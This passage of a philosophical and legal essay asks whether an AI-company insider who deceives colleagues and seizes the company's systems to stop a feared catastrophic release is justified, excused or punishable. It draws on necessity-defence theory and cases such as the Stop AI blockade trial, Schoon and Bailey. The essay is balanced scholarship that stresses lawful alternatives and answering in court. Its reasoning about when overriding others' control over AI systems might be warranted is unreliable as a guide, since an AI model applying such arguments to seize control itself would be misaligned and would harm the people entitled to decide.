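Real insiders would probably have several motives, such as fear of a catastrophe, resentment of the managers who ignored them, and pleasure at finally being in charge. Gardner's theory doesn't require every motive to be good, but it does require people to act for at least one reason that the opposing reasons don't defeat. He also distinguishes being justified from deserving credit. Somebody can be justified in doing the right thing for a dull or selfish reason, but we admire people who do it for the reasons that matter most.

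Edwards (2023), in *Justification and Motivation*, describes Andrew Simester's objection that Gardner is too lenient. Suppose an attacker tries to push me aside to kill the person behind me. I don't know about that person, and I kill the attacker merely to avoid being pushed. Together, the reasons for killing the attacker outweigh the reasons against it, so none of them counts as defeated, not even my trivial one. Gardner's test therefore seems to justify me. Simester would require the reason I acted on to be enough by itself to justify the killing.

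Similarly, suppose the insider stops a catastrophic release because it would have cost them a promotion. On Gardner's test, the catastrophe they didn't care about might make their petty reason good enough, but on Simester's it can't. Gardner can avoid this result if the act is a crime, because he thinks a criminal prohibition rules out every reason for breaking it except those that a defence allows. A necessity defence might allow the prevention of deaths as a reason, but surely not promotion or a desire for power.

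Simester's test also deals sensibly with mixed motives. An insider who seizes power to prevent a catastrophe isn't disqualified by also enjoying it, because preventing the catastrophe is enough by itself to justify the seizure. The motives are harder to separate in an insider who wouldn't have acted without the prospect of power. If Yudkowsky is right about how people deceive themselves when seizing power, insiders may not know whether this is true of them. Observers can learn more from how much control an insider took and how soon they gave it up than from what the insider says about their motives.

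Edwards argues that Simester's test is also too lenient. A surgeon operates to save a patient's life without checking for consent, which she thinks is irrelevant. By luck, the patient does consent. The surgeon acted for a good enough reason, but she is still to blame for not caring what the patient wanted. Edwards therefore adds a third condition, that the agent must have reasonable grounds for thinking the reason good enough. He compares a justified act to a basketball shot that goes in because of the player's skill. If a gust of wind blows the ball through the hoop, the shot succeeds but the player can't take credit for it.

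I said earlier that an insider who acts on a private conviction and happens to be right may still be to blame. Under Edwards's condition, the insider also lacks a justification, even though the seizure saved everyone. This is less harsh than it sounds, because Edwards allows that the facts can permit an act that the agent isn't justified in doing, so the seizure may still have been permissible. The insider's colleagues can be glad of the seizure and still not want the insider to make the next decision.

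### Warranted acts

Some theorists think version B shows that we need more categories than justification and excuse. In *Answering for Crime*, Antony Duff proposes a third kind of defence for someone who reasonably but wrongly believes an act to be justified. He calls such acts "warranted", though Greenawalt uses the same word for acts he regards as justified. Douglas Husak develops the idea in *Beyond the Justification/Excuse Dichotomy* (2011). He points out that some people plainly don't deserve punishment even though their pleas don't fit easily into either category, and he considers other kinds of case that need their own distinctions.

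The proposal suits the insider in version B. They would resent an excuse, because they reasoned as well as anyone could have and didn't give way to fear. But their colleagues lost their work for nothing and would resent hearing the act called justified. Calling the act warranted lets us say that the insider decided well and that the decision turned out to be a mistake.

The new label would change little in practice, however. The rules on whether other people may resist the seizure or help with it, and on whether the insider owes compensation, would presumably be the same as for an excused act. The main advantage of the third category is that it describes the insider more fairly.

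Someone like Dadson deserves the full punishment if justification depends on his reasons, but only the punishment for an attempt if it depends on the facts of the deed. Robinson and Darley (1998), in *Testing Competing Theories of Justification*, tested experimentally which theory matches the community's intuitions. They concluded that people's intuitions fit the theory based on the facts, which Hurd and Robinson hold, and conflict with the one based on reasons.

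This is a problem for Gardner's side in so far as both sides claim public support. It doesn't show that the theory is false, and people might punish Dadson less for another reason, such as the fact that the man he shot was a persistent thief. Robinson and Darley also discuss changing the verdicts that juries can return, which would matter in version B. A plain "not guilty" might look like approval of the seizure, whereas a verdict that the act was wrong but the insider blameless would show the colleagues that the court recognised what had happened to them.

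### Careless beliefs and false moral beliefs

Everyone in this dispute blames the insider in version C, but the philosophers Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have given an argument that might clear even them:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
2. They are to blame for being ignorant only if the ignorance resulted from something blameworthy they did earlier, such as deciding not to check.
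3. If they didn't realise at the time that the earlier act was wrong, it was also done in ignorance, and the same questions arise about that.
4. So every case of blame must lead back to a moment when the person knew that they were doing wrong.

Such moments may be rare. Many careless people don't notice their carelessness, and the insider in version C may have believed that their checks were adequate. Zimmerman concludes that far fewer people are to blame than we suppose, and Rosen concludes that we can seldom be confident that anyone is to blame.

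Hurd's account of blame is incompatible with this, because she thinks people can be blamed simply for failing to draw the right conclusion from evidence they had. Most of us would agree with her that a surgeon who forgets to look at the chart is to blame. The law doesn't require a moment of knowing wrongdoing either, although it sometimes lets a careless belief count in a defendant's favour for another reason. English courts have allowed people to plead self-defence when they honestly but unreasonably believed they were under attack. Gardner calls this rule absurd and thinks it survives only because judges treat the absence of self-defence as part of the definition of the crime.

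Even if Rosen and Zimmerman are right, I doubt their argument would excuse many insiders. Someone who plans a seizure in secret usually keeps quiet because they know well-informed people would disagree. If they also know how often people in their position are wrong, then at some point they probably did wrong knowingly, which the argument requires for blame.

The argument applies to moral ignorance as well as factual ignorance. Suppose an insider accurately estimates that a seizure has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. They do the sum from the earlier worked example and sincerely conclude that it would be right to ruin their colleagues' careers to save 8,000 lives in expectation. If this is a mistake, it's a moral one, since they have the facts right. Rosen and Zimmerman would treat it like any other mistake and ask whether the insider is to blame for making it.

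Elizabeth Harman disagrees. She thinks people are to blame for wrongs that come from caring too little about what matters morally, and that having false moral beliefs can be a way of caring too little. One of her examples is a member of a Mafia family who believes loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect the family's business. On her view, his sincerity doesn't excuse him. By contrast, a host who puts poison in a guest's coffee because he thinks it is sugar may care about the guest as much as he should.

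Hurd makes a similar point in a footnote. She says a person must intend to kill to be guilty of murder but needn't know that murder is wrong, just as people can generally be liable without knowing the law.

Harman's view is convincing about the Mafia member, but the insider with the one-in-a-million chance is harder to judge. They care a great deal about other people, perhaps more than most of us do. Thoughtful people disagree about how to weigh tiny chances of enormous benefits, so the insider may have made an honest mistake on a difficult question. But if they had left their colleagues out of the calculation, or thought of them only as obstacles, they would have shown the kind of indifference Harman has in mind, and concern for eight billion strangers wouldn't make up for it.

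### A danger the insider helped to create

An insider who helped cause the emergency can also be blamed for the earlier decision that led to it. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, gives the example of a camper van whose defective muffler starts a forest fire. The owner burns a firebreak to limit the damage. Several American states at the time denied the lesser-evils defence to anyone who had contributed to the emergency, even without fault. Colorado's statute, for example, required the emergency to have arisen "through no conduct of the actor". Under such a rule, the owner would be guilty of arson for burning the firebreak.

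Robinson thinks rules like this are irrational. He points out that some states denied self-defence to people who had "provoked" an attack, even if they had done nothing wrong. Someone who painted their house a colour that enraged the neighbour would apparently have no right to defend themselves if the neighbour attacked them. Colorado's rule would also have given the owner of the camper van a reason to let the forest burn.

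The rule would work even worse at AI companies. Almost everyone with enough access to stop a dangerous system has contributed to it somehow, if only by writing ordinary code years before anyone suspected a problem. Denying the defence to anyone who helped cause the danger would therefore exclude nearly everyone who could use it. The Model Penal Code is milder, because it withholds the defence from people who carelessly caused the emergency only if the charge is one of carelessness.

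Christopher (2017), in *Exculpation as Inculpation*, says that the law mostly denies the defence to people who have contrived it, on the principle that they have "unclean hands". Most theorists would grant the defence and punish the person for the earlier conduct instead. Alexander (2011), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense*, finds nothing puzzling about this, because he thinks we should judge people separately each time they act. The owner of the camper van did right to burn the firebreak, even if driving with a defective muffler was reckless.

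If we judge the insider in this way, the seizure in version A is as right as it would have been if a stranger had built the system. Whether the insider was wrong to build it depends on what they knew at the time:

- An engineer who had no reason to expect any danger has done nothing wrong at either time.
- An engineer who ignored warnings was careless when building the system, and stopping it later doesn't change that.
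- An engineer who thought that the system might well kill everyone, and built it because a competitor would otherwise do so first, took a deliberate gamble with other people's lives.

The last engineer has the most to answer for, and can't claim to have been surprised. Coady's test for claims of necessity counts heavily against them if they never tried to create a lawful way to stop the system, even though taking control was the right choice at the time.

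A practical weakness of Alexander's approach is that the earlier conduct may not be a crime. The law forbids things like driving with a defective muffler, but building an AI system that later turns out to be dangerous may have been legal. In that case, a court that followed him would acquit the insider of the seizure and have nothing else to convict them of. This might be a good reason to pass laws about building dangerous systems, but it is a poor reason to punish the person who stopped one, because their colleagues who built it and did nothing would go free.

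Moral judgments don't depend on whether a crime was committed. I argued earlier that the public should compensate the colleagues in version A, because the insider acted for everyone's benefit. If the insider knowingly helped to create the danger, it is fairer for the insider and the company to pay. The insider's apology should also cover the years they spent building the system, and for that part they can sincerely say that they would not do it again.

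The worst case is an insider who deliberately makes a system dangerous to have grounds for taking control. Christopher's equivalent is a man who taunts someone into attacking him so that he can kill the attacker in self-defence. Once the danger is real, even this insider ought to stop the release, despite their bad motives. But creating the danger and stopping it were parts of one plan to gain power, and most people will feel that such a person should not be able to plead necessity at all. Alexander's view can accommodate most of that feeling, because it allows heavy punishment for creating the danger and for every later wrong the insider intended it to bring about, including the seizure.

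## How courts have judged pleas of necessity against feared catastrophe

No insider appears to have stood trial for seizing an AI company's systems. The closest case is that of Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who went to jail in August 2026 for helping to blockade an AI company's headquarters. She argued that the danger of AI made the blockade necessary. Courts have usually rejected similar pleas from people protesting against wars, pipelines and airports.

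### The chained doors

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on building superhuman AI, went to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. One member, Guido Reichstadter, told the crowd that they had "the right of necessity" to act against an imminent threat to their lives. He then chained and locked the front door, and Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of the door. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.

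OpenAI called the police. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors* says officers offered to let the protesters continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

Kaufmyn had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than forty years. She and her two co-defendants admitted what they had done and told reporters they were going to court to draw attention to their cause. Before a hearing in November 2025 she said there was a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", and asked what other people would do if they believed that. The defence served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage, but a judge quashed it in December.

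Kaufmyn was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to plead necessity. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has long warned about the dangers of AI, testified for the defence. In June 2026 the jury convicted her of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot.

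According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the first of these because of "first amendment issues". Kaufmyn was sentenced to 14 days in jail and had to serve seven of them, starting on 14 August. She also owed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

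### Whether the jury considered necessity

In the United States, a judge usually decides whether a defendant can put necessity to the jury. The defendant needs enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept every part of the defence. Otherwise, the judge won't instruct the jurors on necessity and may also exclude the evidence supporting it.

When Kaufmyn's trial opened, Begert had not yet decided whether to allow her plea of necessity, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Accounts published after the verdict imply that he did. NDTV, drawing on a report in the Guardian, quotes the AI researcher David Krueger as saying that the jury "rejected" her necessity defence. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* also says the jury rejected her argument.

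These accounts don't settle whether the jurors considered the necessity defense. Krueger is a supporter whose nonprofit is loosely affiliated with Stop AI, and the district attorney's announcement doesn't mention the defense. If Begert had refused to instruct the jurors on necessity, they would probably still have convicted Kaufmyn, and a newspaper might still have written that they rejected her argument. Russell's testimony is a better sign that they considered it, since judges who exclude necessity often exclude its expert witnesses too. But his testimony could also have been relevant to what Kaufmyn believed and intended.

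Another judge had recently restricted what Russell could say. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its conversion into a for-profit company, and his lawyer wanted Russell to tell the jury about AI risks in general. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* quotes Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's answer: "He can testify to the risks I've found credible". Human extinction had little to do with Musk's case, which concerned what OpenAI had done with a charity, whereas the danger is the main thing a defendant pleading necessity wants to prove.

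### California's six conditions

California judges have a standard instruction for necessity, CALCRIM No. 3403. It says that a defendant is not guilty if she proves that each of the following is more likely than not to be true:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
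4. She actually believed that her acts were necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person in the circumstances would have believed this too.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Kaufmyn could satisfy the third, fourth and sixth conditions fairly easily, because a locked door at an empty office endangered hardly anyone, nobody seems to have doubted her sincerity, and she didn't build the systems she feared.

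The first condition was much harder to meet. Members of Stop AI often cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has said there is a 20% chance that AI could "wipe us out". A gas leak with a 20% chance of blowing up a block of flats is obviously an emergency, even though the explosion probably won't happen, so the low probability alone didn't defeat the plea. The problem was timing, because Kaufmyn feared a catastrophe within one to three years and nothing in particular was going to happen at OpenAI that Saturday.

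The second condition was hard to meet because she could have kept protesting from the sidewalk or campaigned for new laws. After she was sentenced, she told Gazetteer SF that the group was turning to City Hall because the legislators there are "the ones that need to stop those companies". A prosecutor would have argued much the same, though she may have concluded this only after the blockade failed.

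The fifth condition is that a reasonable person would have thought the blockade *necessary to prevent* the harm, so a reasonable fear of AI is not enough. A juror could have believed everything Russell said and still not seen how chaining the door of a closed office would save anyone.

In version A, the danger is real and only the seizure can avert it, so the insider meets the first two conditions. In court they would still have to prove both, about a catastrophe that never happened. They might also fail the sixth condition if they had done important work on the system. The instruction is unclear about version B, where there is no danger but the insider reasonably believes there is. The fourth and fifth conditions concern beliefs, but the first two are worded as facts, so a juror reading them literally would ask whether there was an emergency, not whether the insider had good reason to think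 so.

In California, someone whose necessity plea fails may still have a defence if they honestly believed that necessity made their conduct lawful. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case* describes an activist whom the court did not allow to plead necessity. The judges held that he should still have been able to argue that he honestly believed this, because such a mistake can negate the specific intent that some offences require. One of those offences is trespass with intent to interfere with a business, which was also among Kaufmyn's charges. The activist's claim was a good one, since a law professor and a former prosecutor had told him his plan was legal.

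This defence denies part of the offence, so it neither justifies the act nor quite excuses it. It would do little for an insider charged with an offence that doesn't require specific intent, and an insider who planned in secret may not have asked a lawyer.

### Earlier protesters

The leading American ruling on necessity and protest is *United States v. Schoon*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1991. About thirty people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest American involvement in El Salvador. They chanted, splashed fake blood and disrupted the office's work until the police arrested some of them. The trial judge refused to let the defendants plead necessity because the harm was not immediate, the protest would not prevent it, and they had legal alternatives.

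The appeals court agreed but went further. It distinguished direct civil disobedience, which means breaking the very law one objects to, from indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking some other law to make a point. Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters were practising the direct kind. The Tucson protesters had nothing against the laws on obstructing tax offices. The court held that necessity could never justify indirect civil disobedience, for three reasons:

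- A lawful government policy doesn't count as a harm that people may break the law to prevent.
- The protest could stop the policy only if somebody else, such as Congress, decided to change it.
- Protesters can always petition Congress, so they always have a legal alternative.

One of the three judges, Ferdinand Fernandez, agreed with the result but wasn't sure that necessity rests on utilitarian reasoning alone. He thought it might also depend on what conduct is right and proper in the circumstances.

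*Schoon* doesn't bind California's state courts, and it fits Kaufmyn's case only partly. She wasn't protesting the law of trespass, so by the court's definition her disobedience was indirect. But she was blocking the company she thought was creating the danger, whereas the tax office in Tucson wasn't conducting the war that the *Schoon* defendants opposed. The court's first reason also fits her case badly, because the legislature hadn't forbidden OpenAI to build superhuman AI, but nobody in government had adopted a policy that it should.

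Some climate activists have got further with this plea. In October 2016 a group known as the Valve Turners shut off pipelines carrying Canadian crude oil into the United States. In Minnesota the trial judge allowed the defendants to plead necessity, and an appeals court let his decision stand. But the jury never considered the plea. At the trial in October 2018, the judge acquitted the defendants as soon as the prosecution had presented its case, because it hadn't proved that they damaged the pipeline.

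Ken Ward, who took part in the same protest in Washington State, stood trial twice because the first jury couldn't agree. The second jury convicted him of burglary, but in 2019 an appeals court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had wrongly barred his necessity defence. Ward had offered evidence that years of lawful campaigning against climate change had failed. The judges thought a jury should decide whether he still had a reasonable legal alternative, whereas *Schoon* held that such an alternative always exists.

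In March 2018, a Boston judge, Mary Ann Driscoll, found thirteen climate protesters who had tried to obstruct the building of a gas pipeline not responsible by reason of necessity, after letting them explain themselves in court. Just before the trial, prosecutors had reduced the criminal charges to civil infractions, which are closer to a parking ticket than to a crime, so there was no jury. People often describe the ruling as the first time an American court acquitted climate protesters on grounds of necessity, but it wasn't an acquittal on a criminal charge, and a trial court's finding doesn't bind other judges.

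In November 2022 a criminal court in the German city of Flensburg acquitted one of a group of activists who had occupied trees in a small wood to stop a developer from felling them and building a hotel. The court found the activist's trespass justified by necessity under section 34 of the criminal code, partly because the German constitution commits the state to protecting the natural foundations of life. In August 2023 the higher regional court in Schleswig overturned the acquittal and sent the case back.

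In Britain, too, not every defendant gets to argue necessity before a jury. The Canary, a campaigning news site, reports that a judge ruled out necessity, self-defence and reasonable excuse in the case of two people who sprayed paint in a Heathrow terminal in 2024 as a climate protest. One of those involved said they had not expected the protest to change government policy. Someone who says this has made a case for protest but has almost given up the claim of necessity, because that defence requires the act to prevent the harm.

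### Why imminence and alternatives matter so much

All these defendants feared a harm that would develop slowly. A person who breaks a window to rescue a child from a fire can show that the danger was minutes away and that nobody else was there, but someone who blocks a pipeline or an office is worried about years of decisions by many people, which a single blockade won't stop.

Courts rely on imminence because it is a fairly good test of whether anyone with authority could have dealt with the problem instead. If the harm is two years away, there is time to warn officials, sue the company or elect somebody else. Judges can also check a date more easily than a prediction about climate or AI.

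The last chance to prevent a harm sometimes comes long before the harm itself. If a ship is about to leave port with a hidden bomb that will explode in a month, and nobody will be able to reach it at sea, the emergency already exists. Similarly, an AI system might do nothing terrible for a year after its release but become impossible to recall on the first day. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether waiting would remove the last chance to prevent the harm than to ask how soon the harm will come. This is roughly the test in the Model Penal Code's version of the defence.

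This would help the insider more than Kaufmyn, because the insider can name the release and the hour after which it would be too late. Reichstadter told KQED that nobody knows how close the edge of the cliff is. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the group had to act on that Saturday.

The requirement that the act be effective excludes most protests, since they work by changing other people's minds. Reichstadter said the blockades had "gotten attention around the world", and attention could conceivably lead to a law that prevents a catastrophe. But many acts could attract attention, and some legal ones might have attracted more. A defendant claiming that this crime was necessary would have to show why nothing legal would have done as well.

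Courts can be too quick to find legal alternatives. *Schoon* counts a letter to Congress as an alternative even if it will not be read in time. Under California's jury instruction, only an "adequate" legal alternative defeats the defence, which seems the better test. Ward's appeal shows that judges can apply a similar test without acquitting every defendant, because they only have to let the jury hear the evidence.

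### The argument from democracy

These technical reasons reflect a view that elected legislators should decide how to respond to disputed dangers. People disagree in good faith about how dangerous AI is, as they do about nuclear weapons and oil. In a democracy they settle such questions by voting for legislators, and every vote counts equally. Someone who breaks the law to impose their own estimate of the danger takes a larger share of the decision than anyone else has. If a jury then acquits them because their estimate was right, it replaces the public's decision with its own, and another jury may decide the opposite.

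The US Supreme Court applied a version of this argument in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001). The cooperative wanted to plead necessity because seriously ill people needed marijuana. The court answered that the defense can't succeed when the legislature has already weighed the values at stake, as Congress had by deciding that the drug had no accepted medical use. German courts reason similarly about section 34. If the law provides a procedure for resolving a conflict, such as objecting to a building plan, people can't skip it and plead necessity.

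The argument is strongest where the authorities have made a decision. Critics of the hotel in Flensburg could take part in the planning process, and a court that let those who lost occupy the trees would make the process pointless. The argument is weaker where the legislature has not addressed the danger. Legislators who have never considered a danger haven't decided that people must put up with it, and it would be odd to treat the absence of a law on AI as a decision about human extinction. However, defenders can reply that leaving something legal is also a choice, especially if campaigners have asked for a ban and the legislature has declined.

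Another difficulty is that voters can decide only about what they know, and an insider may have evidence that the company has kept from the public. The seizure then doesn't override a public decision about the evidence, because there has been none. But the natural remedy would be to publish the evidence or give it to a regulator, so that the public could decide. There is too little time for this only if the danger is as close as the insider thinks.

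The argument also assumes that the people in danger have a vote. Most of those an AI catastrophe would kill live outside the company's home country, and many are children. They can therefore object to the legislature's decision, but that doesn't show that a private person should decide for them, because they didn't choose the insider either.

The democratic argument therefore can't rule out necessity altogether. A person may break a window to save a child even though the city council could have passed a law about windows. The argument applies when the public could deal with the danger but the lawbreaker doesn't want to wait or doesn't like the public's answer. It fits Kaufmyn's blockade quite well, because superhuman AI was a live political question and there was still time to address it politically. It fits the insider in version A much less well, because the catastrophe will kill the public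 before it can vote.

### What a verdict can establish

Jurors who convict don't usually explain which part of a defence failed. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the verdict surprised her after Russell's testimony and made her "disappointed in humans". She took it as a judgment about the danger, and it may have been, but a juror who was terrified of AI could also have convicted her because the office was closed. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called the verdict a message against protesters who "endanger public safety as a means to an end", but four convictions aren't enough to support that reading either.

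The acquittals are just as hard to interpret. The Valve Turners in Minnesota went free because of a gap in the evidence, and the Boston protesters because a judge, ruling on an infraction, believed them. No jury in either case considered whether the danger of climate change justifies breaking the law. Jurors also sometimes acquit people they think are legally guilty, out of sympathy or because they dislike the law, and they don't have to give their reasons.

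Verdicts are better evidence about legal categories. Judges mostly treat necessity as a claim that the defendant did right, so they worry that accepting it would mean announcing that pipelines or AI companies are fair targets. Accepting an excuse wouldn't have that effect, but these defendants didn't want to be excused. In a notice for an earlier trial, Stop AI said necessity meant "our actions were justified because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". Gazetteer SF wrote that the defence "excuses illegal conduct", a common description but not what the group meant.

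Kaufmyn's statements fit the same pattern. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, quotes her as saying that she isn't the one who should be in jail. Before the trial, she had said she was "willing to accept the consequences". These are consistent, since people can accept a penalty they think they don't deserve.

None of this settles whether Kaufmyn did wrong. A legislature or court may have good reasons to refuse a defence even to some people who acted well, as Berman's separation of legal from moral verdicts allows. Judges' reasons are still morally relevant. If the blockade couldn't prevent the harm, that is a reason to doubt that it was necessary, morally as well as legally. But one can defend a small, peaceful, open crime without claiming it was necessary. It might be a reasonable way to get people to listen, and most of us judge earlier protesters by whether their cause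 was just and their methods decent.

### From a blockade to a seizure

The seizure would be far more serious than the blockade. The police ended the blockade by cutting a chain, and the company's staff weren't at work. The seizure would deceive colleagues, shut out the authorities and might be very hard to reverse. Kaufmyn also acted in front of reporters, so she couldn't control what people learned about her act, whereas the insider would control much of the evidence.

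An insider would nonetheless do better on some parts of the defence. The seizure itself stops the release without the insider having to persuade Congress or anyone else, so *Schoon*'s second reason doesn't apply. In version A, the danger also has a specific date.

Kaufmyn probably has a stronger case than an insider on lawful alternatives. A retired teacher can only write letters and protest, and people may ignore both. An insider can object to managers, go to the board or take evidence to the government. A 2025 California law protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. It relies mainly on disclosure, reports and fines, so it might not stop a release overnight, but a judge would want to know why the insider hadn't used it.

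California's third condition would restrain few insiders, since almost any harm looks small beside human extinction. Stop AI has faced this problem. One of its founders left in November 2025 after a dispute over whether to remain non-violent, and the group said publicly that it feared he might get a weapon to use against AI company employees. Its other members remained non-violent because of their own principles, not because of the balance of harms. A judge who let a blockader plead necessity to prevent human extinction would have to consider what the next defendant might do on the same ground.

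Courts have a rule that would distinguish an insider who briefly takes over a company's systems to stop a release from one who keeps control of them. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), prisoners who had escaped from a jail in Washington, DC, said that they had fled fires, beatings and threats. The Supreme Court held that even if this was true, they could not rely on necessity or duress unless they had made a genuine effort to give themselves up once the danger had passed. Escape is a crime that continues for as long as the prisoner stays away, and the emergency could excuse only the beginning of it. Keeping control of a company's systems is also a continuing act. By this reasoning, an insider who stopped the release and then held on to the systems for a month would need a justification for keeping them that long as well as for stopping the release.

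## Does the wrongdoer owe submission to punishment?

The prisoners in *Bailey* could plead necessity only if they had tried to give themselves up once the danger had passed. Many people would ask the same of the insider. Some also think that someone who breaks the law to prevent a catastrophe should admit it publicly and accept whatever penalty a legitimate court sets, even if breaking the law was right.

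### Camus's assassins

Camus based *The Just Assassins* on the killing of a Russian grand duke in 1905. Kaliayev, who throws the bomb, passes up his first chance because there are children in the carriage. After his arrest, the police offer to spare him if he betrays his comrades, and he refuses. He wants to die because he believes only his own death can answer for the one he caused. The men who hang him serve the despotic government he attacked, and Walzer sees the execution less as their punishment of Kaliayev than as his punishment of himself.

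Walzer doesn't want politicians to die for their crimes. He thinks the play exaggerates a sensible idea that he also sees in civil disobedience, that people who cross a moral or legal limit to do what they believe they should can acknowledge it by accepting punishment or doing penance. In a footnote, he cites Basil the Great, a fourth-century bishop who accepted that killing in war was different from murder but suggested that soldiers who had killed should stay away from communion for three years.

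The state punishes people who practise civil disobedience, who break its laws for moral reasons. But when politicians with dirty hands break moral rules for reasons of state, Walzer says, "no one provides the punishment", largely because they acted as officials. He thinks dirty hands would not be a problem if someone punished them, because we would honour the politician for the good he had done and punish him for the bad. As it is, only the rest of us can make politicians answer for wrongdoing, by arguing about it and through politics.

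The insider is a private person who has broken ordinary criminal laws, so they will probably be prosecuted. Unless the seizure has put them beyond the law's reach, the courts can punish them, and the remaining question is whether that would be fair.

### Whether we may punish someone for doing right

Levy (2006), in *Punishing the dirty*, accepts that people can get dirty hands but thinks we should not punish them for it. He argues that we can blame people only for what they could have avoided, so a politician who had no better alternative did wrong but isn't blameworthy and doesn't deserve punishment. Levy thinks that in a democracy everyone who benefits from such an act shares responsibility for it, and that society should compensate the victims in everyone's name. De Wijze (2012), in *Punishing ‘Dirty Hands’*, sets out Levy's argument and tries to answer it.

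Levy's point about blame fits the insider in version A well, since the only way to avoid deceiving the colleagues was to let everyone die. It fits less well if the insider knowingly helped to build the dangerous system, because the insider could have avoided doing that. His point about shared responsibility is also harder to apply, because nobody chose the insider to act for them, even though everyone benefited from the seizure.

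Tamar Meisels, who treats dirty hands only as an excuse, agrees with Levy about punishment. De Wijze quotes her as saying that punishing an agent who acted in good faith, with proper caution and at some risk to their career, would be equivalent to punishing the innocent, and "simply wrong".

De Wijze grants that the usual theories of punishment can't explain why we should punish someone like this. He thinks deterrence makes no sense here, because we would want the person to do the same thing again. Retribution gives people what they deserve, and this person did the right thing for good reasons. Other philosophers justify punishment as a way to express disapproval, but it is hard to express disapproval of someone we are also honouring.

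He may dismiss deterrence too quickly. Walzer wanted politicians to face a penalty partly so that they would not override moral rules too quickly or too often. The people a penalty would discourage are those who mistakenly think an act is necessary. But punishing the insider in version A to deter the next one is open to Fletcher's objection that a court owes justice to the person in front of it, and Levy and Meisels could fairly say the same.

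De Wijze offers three justifications of his own.

De Wijze's catharsis argument is that people with dirty hands need a way to atone, and public punishment allows the community to forgive them and take them back. He adapts this from Stephen Garvey, who thinks ordinary wrongdoers atone through repentance, apology, reparation and penance. De Wijze admits that only penance carries over easily. An insider who would do it again can't repent in the usual sense, but can still serve a sentence as penance. But atonement mainly helps the person who atones, so it gives the insider a reason to accept punishment without explaining why a court may impose it on an insider who feels no need to atone.

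**Recognition of the evil suffered.** Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, de Wijze argues that accepting punishment is the best way to show that we recognise the humanity of the people we have wronged, even those who meant us harm. He also thinks that without punishment good people too easily persuade themselves that they did nothing wrong. Recognition is his strongest justification, because it concerns the victims. But the colleagues may get more recognition from a full account of what happened, an apology and compensation than from the insider's imprisonment. De Wijze reasonably asks how Levy would compensate a terrorist whom the authorities had tortured, but compensating people who have lost their jobs is much easier.

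We can be causally responsible for terrible things we didn't intend. De Wijze mentions Williams's lorry driver and Oedipus, who blinded himself after learning that he had killed his father and married his mother. These examples show that people may rightly be troubled by what they have done, but they fall well short of showing that the state should punish them. Oedipus punished himself, and hardly anyone thinks we should send a blameless lorry driver to prison.

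As far as De Wijze knows, no existing theory of criminal law allows a court to punish an act it accepts as justified, so a judge who accepted the insider's justification would have to acquit. He suggests that the penalty could instead be removal from office, loss of an election, social ostracism or resignation. For the insider, the equivalent might be permanently losing access to powerful AI systems.

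Levy and Meisels make the stronger case on whether the insider in version A deserves to suffer. But they object to the penalty, and the insider might still have a duty to the public to stand trial, because nobody else knows yet that this is version A. If, as Hurd thinks, even an innocent person may do wrong by resisting arrest, then an insider whose actions give everyone an excellent reason to question their innocence has at least as strong a duty to answer in court.

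That duty holds even if the court gets it wrong. Someone who will accept only an acquittal hasn't agreed to let the court decide. The duty must have some limit, since few people would say that the insider in version A has to submit to an unjust execution. But a disappointing verdict after a fair trial is well within that limit.

### Punishment without a state

Philosophers who write about punishment mostly have the state in mind. Zaibert thinks this makes the subject harder to understand, because it confuses what punishment is with what governments may safely do. On his account, we punish someone when we make them suffer in response to what we take to be their wrongdoing, and friends and relatives do this too. If you read your best friend's diary and discovered that she had done something horrible, you might wonder whether to punish her to teach her a lesson, to deter her from doing it again,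 or because she deserves it. Courts consider the same reasons, but the rules that can lead to a mistrial over improperly obtained evidence don't apply between friends.

The insider will face this kind of punishment whatever a court decides. Former colleagues may refuse to speak to them, and companies may refuse to hire them. Some of that is caution, but some will be meant to hurt. People who punish informally don't have to hear the other side or agree on how much is enough, and they may treat the insider in version A as harshly as the one in version C. The insider can hardly complain if old friends stay away, but it would be strange to say the insider has a duty to accept any amount of hostility from anybody.

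Walzer prefers Camus to Weber because Camus gives a definite penalty for a definite crime, after which the politician's hands are "as clean as human hands can ever be". Zaibert doubts that crimes and penalties are as definite as Walzer needs them to be, and he doesn't share Walzer's objection to leaving the suffering to the wrongdoer's own conscience. Walzer's view seems safer in the insider's case, because someone who has just made an enormous decision for everyone else should not also decide what they owe for it. A fixed penalty is also in the insider's interest, since it comes to an end.

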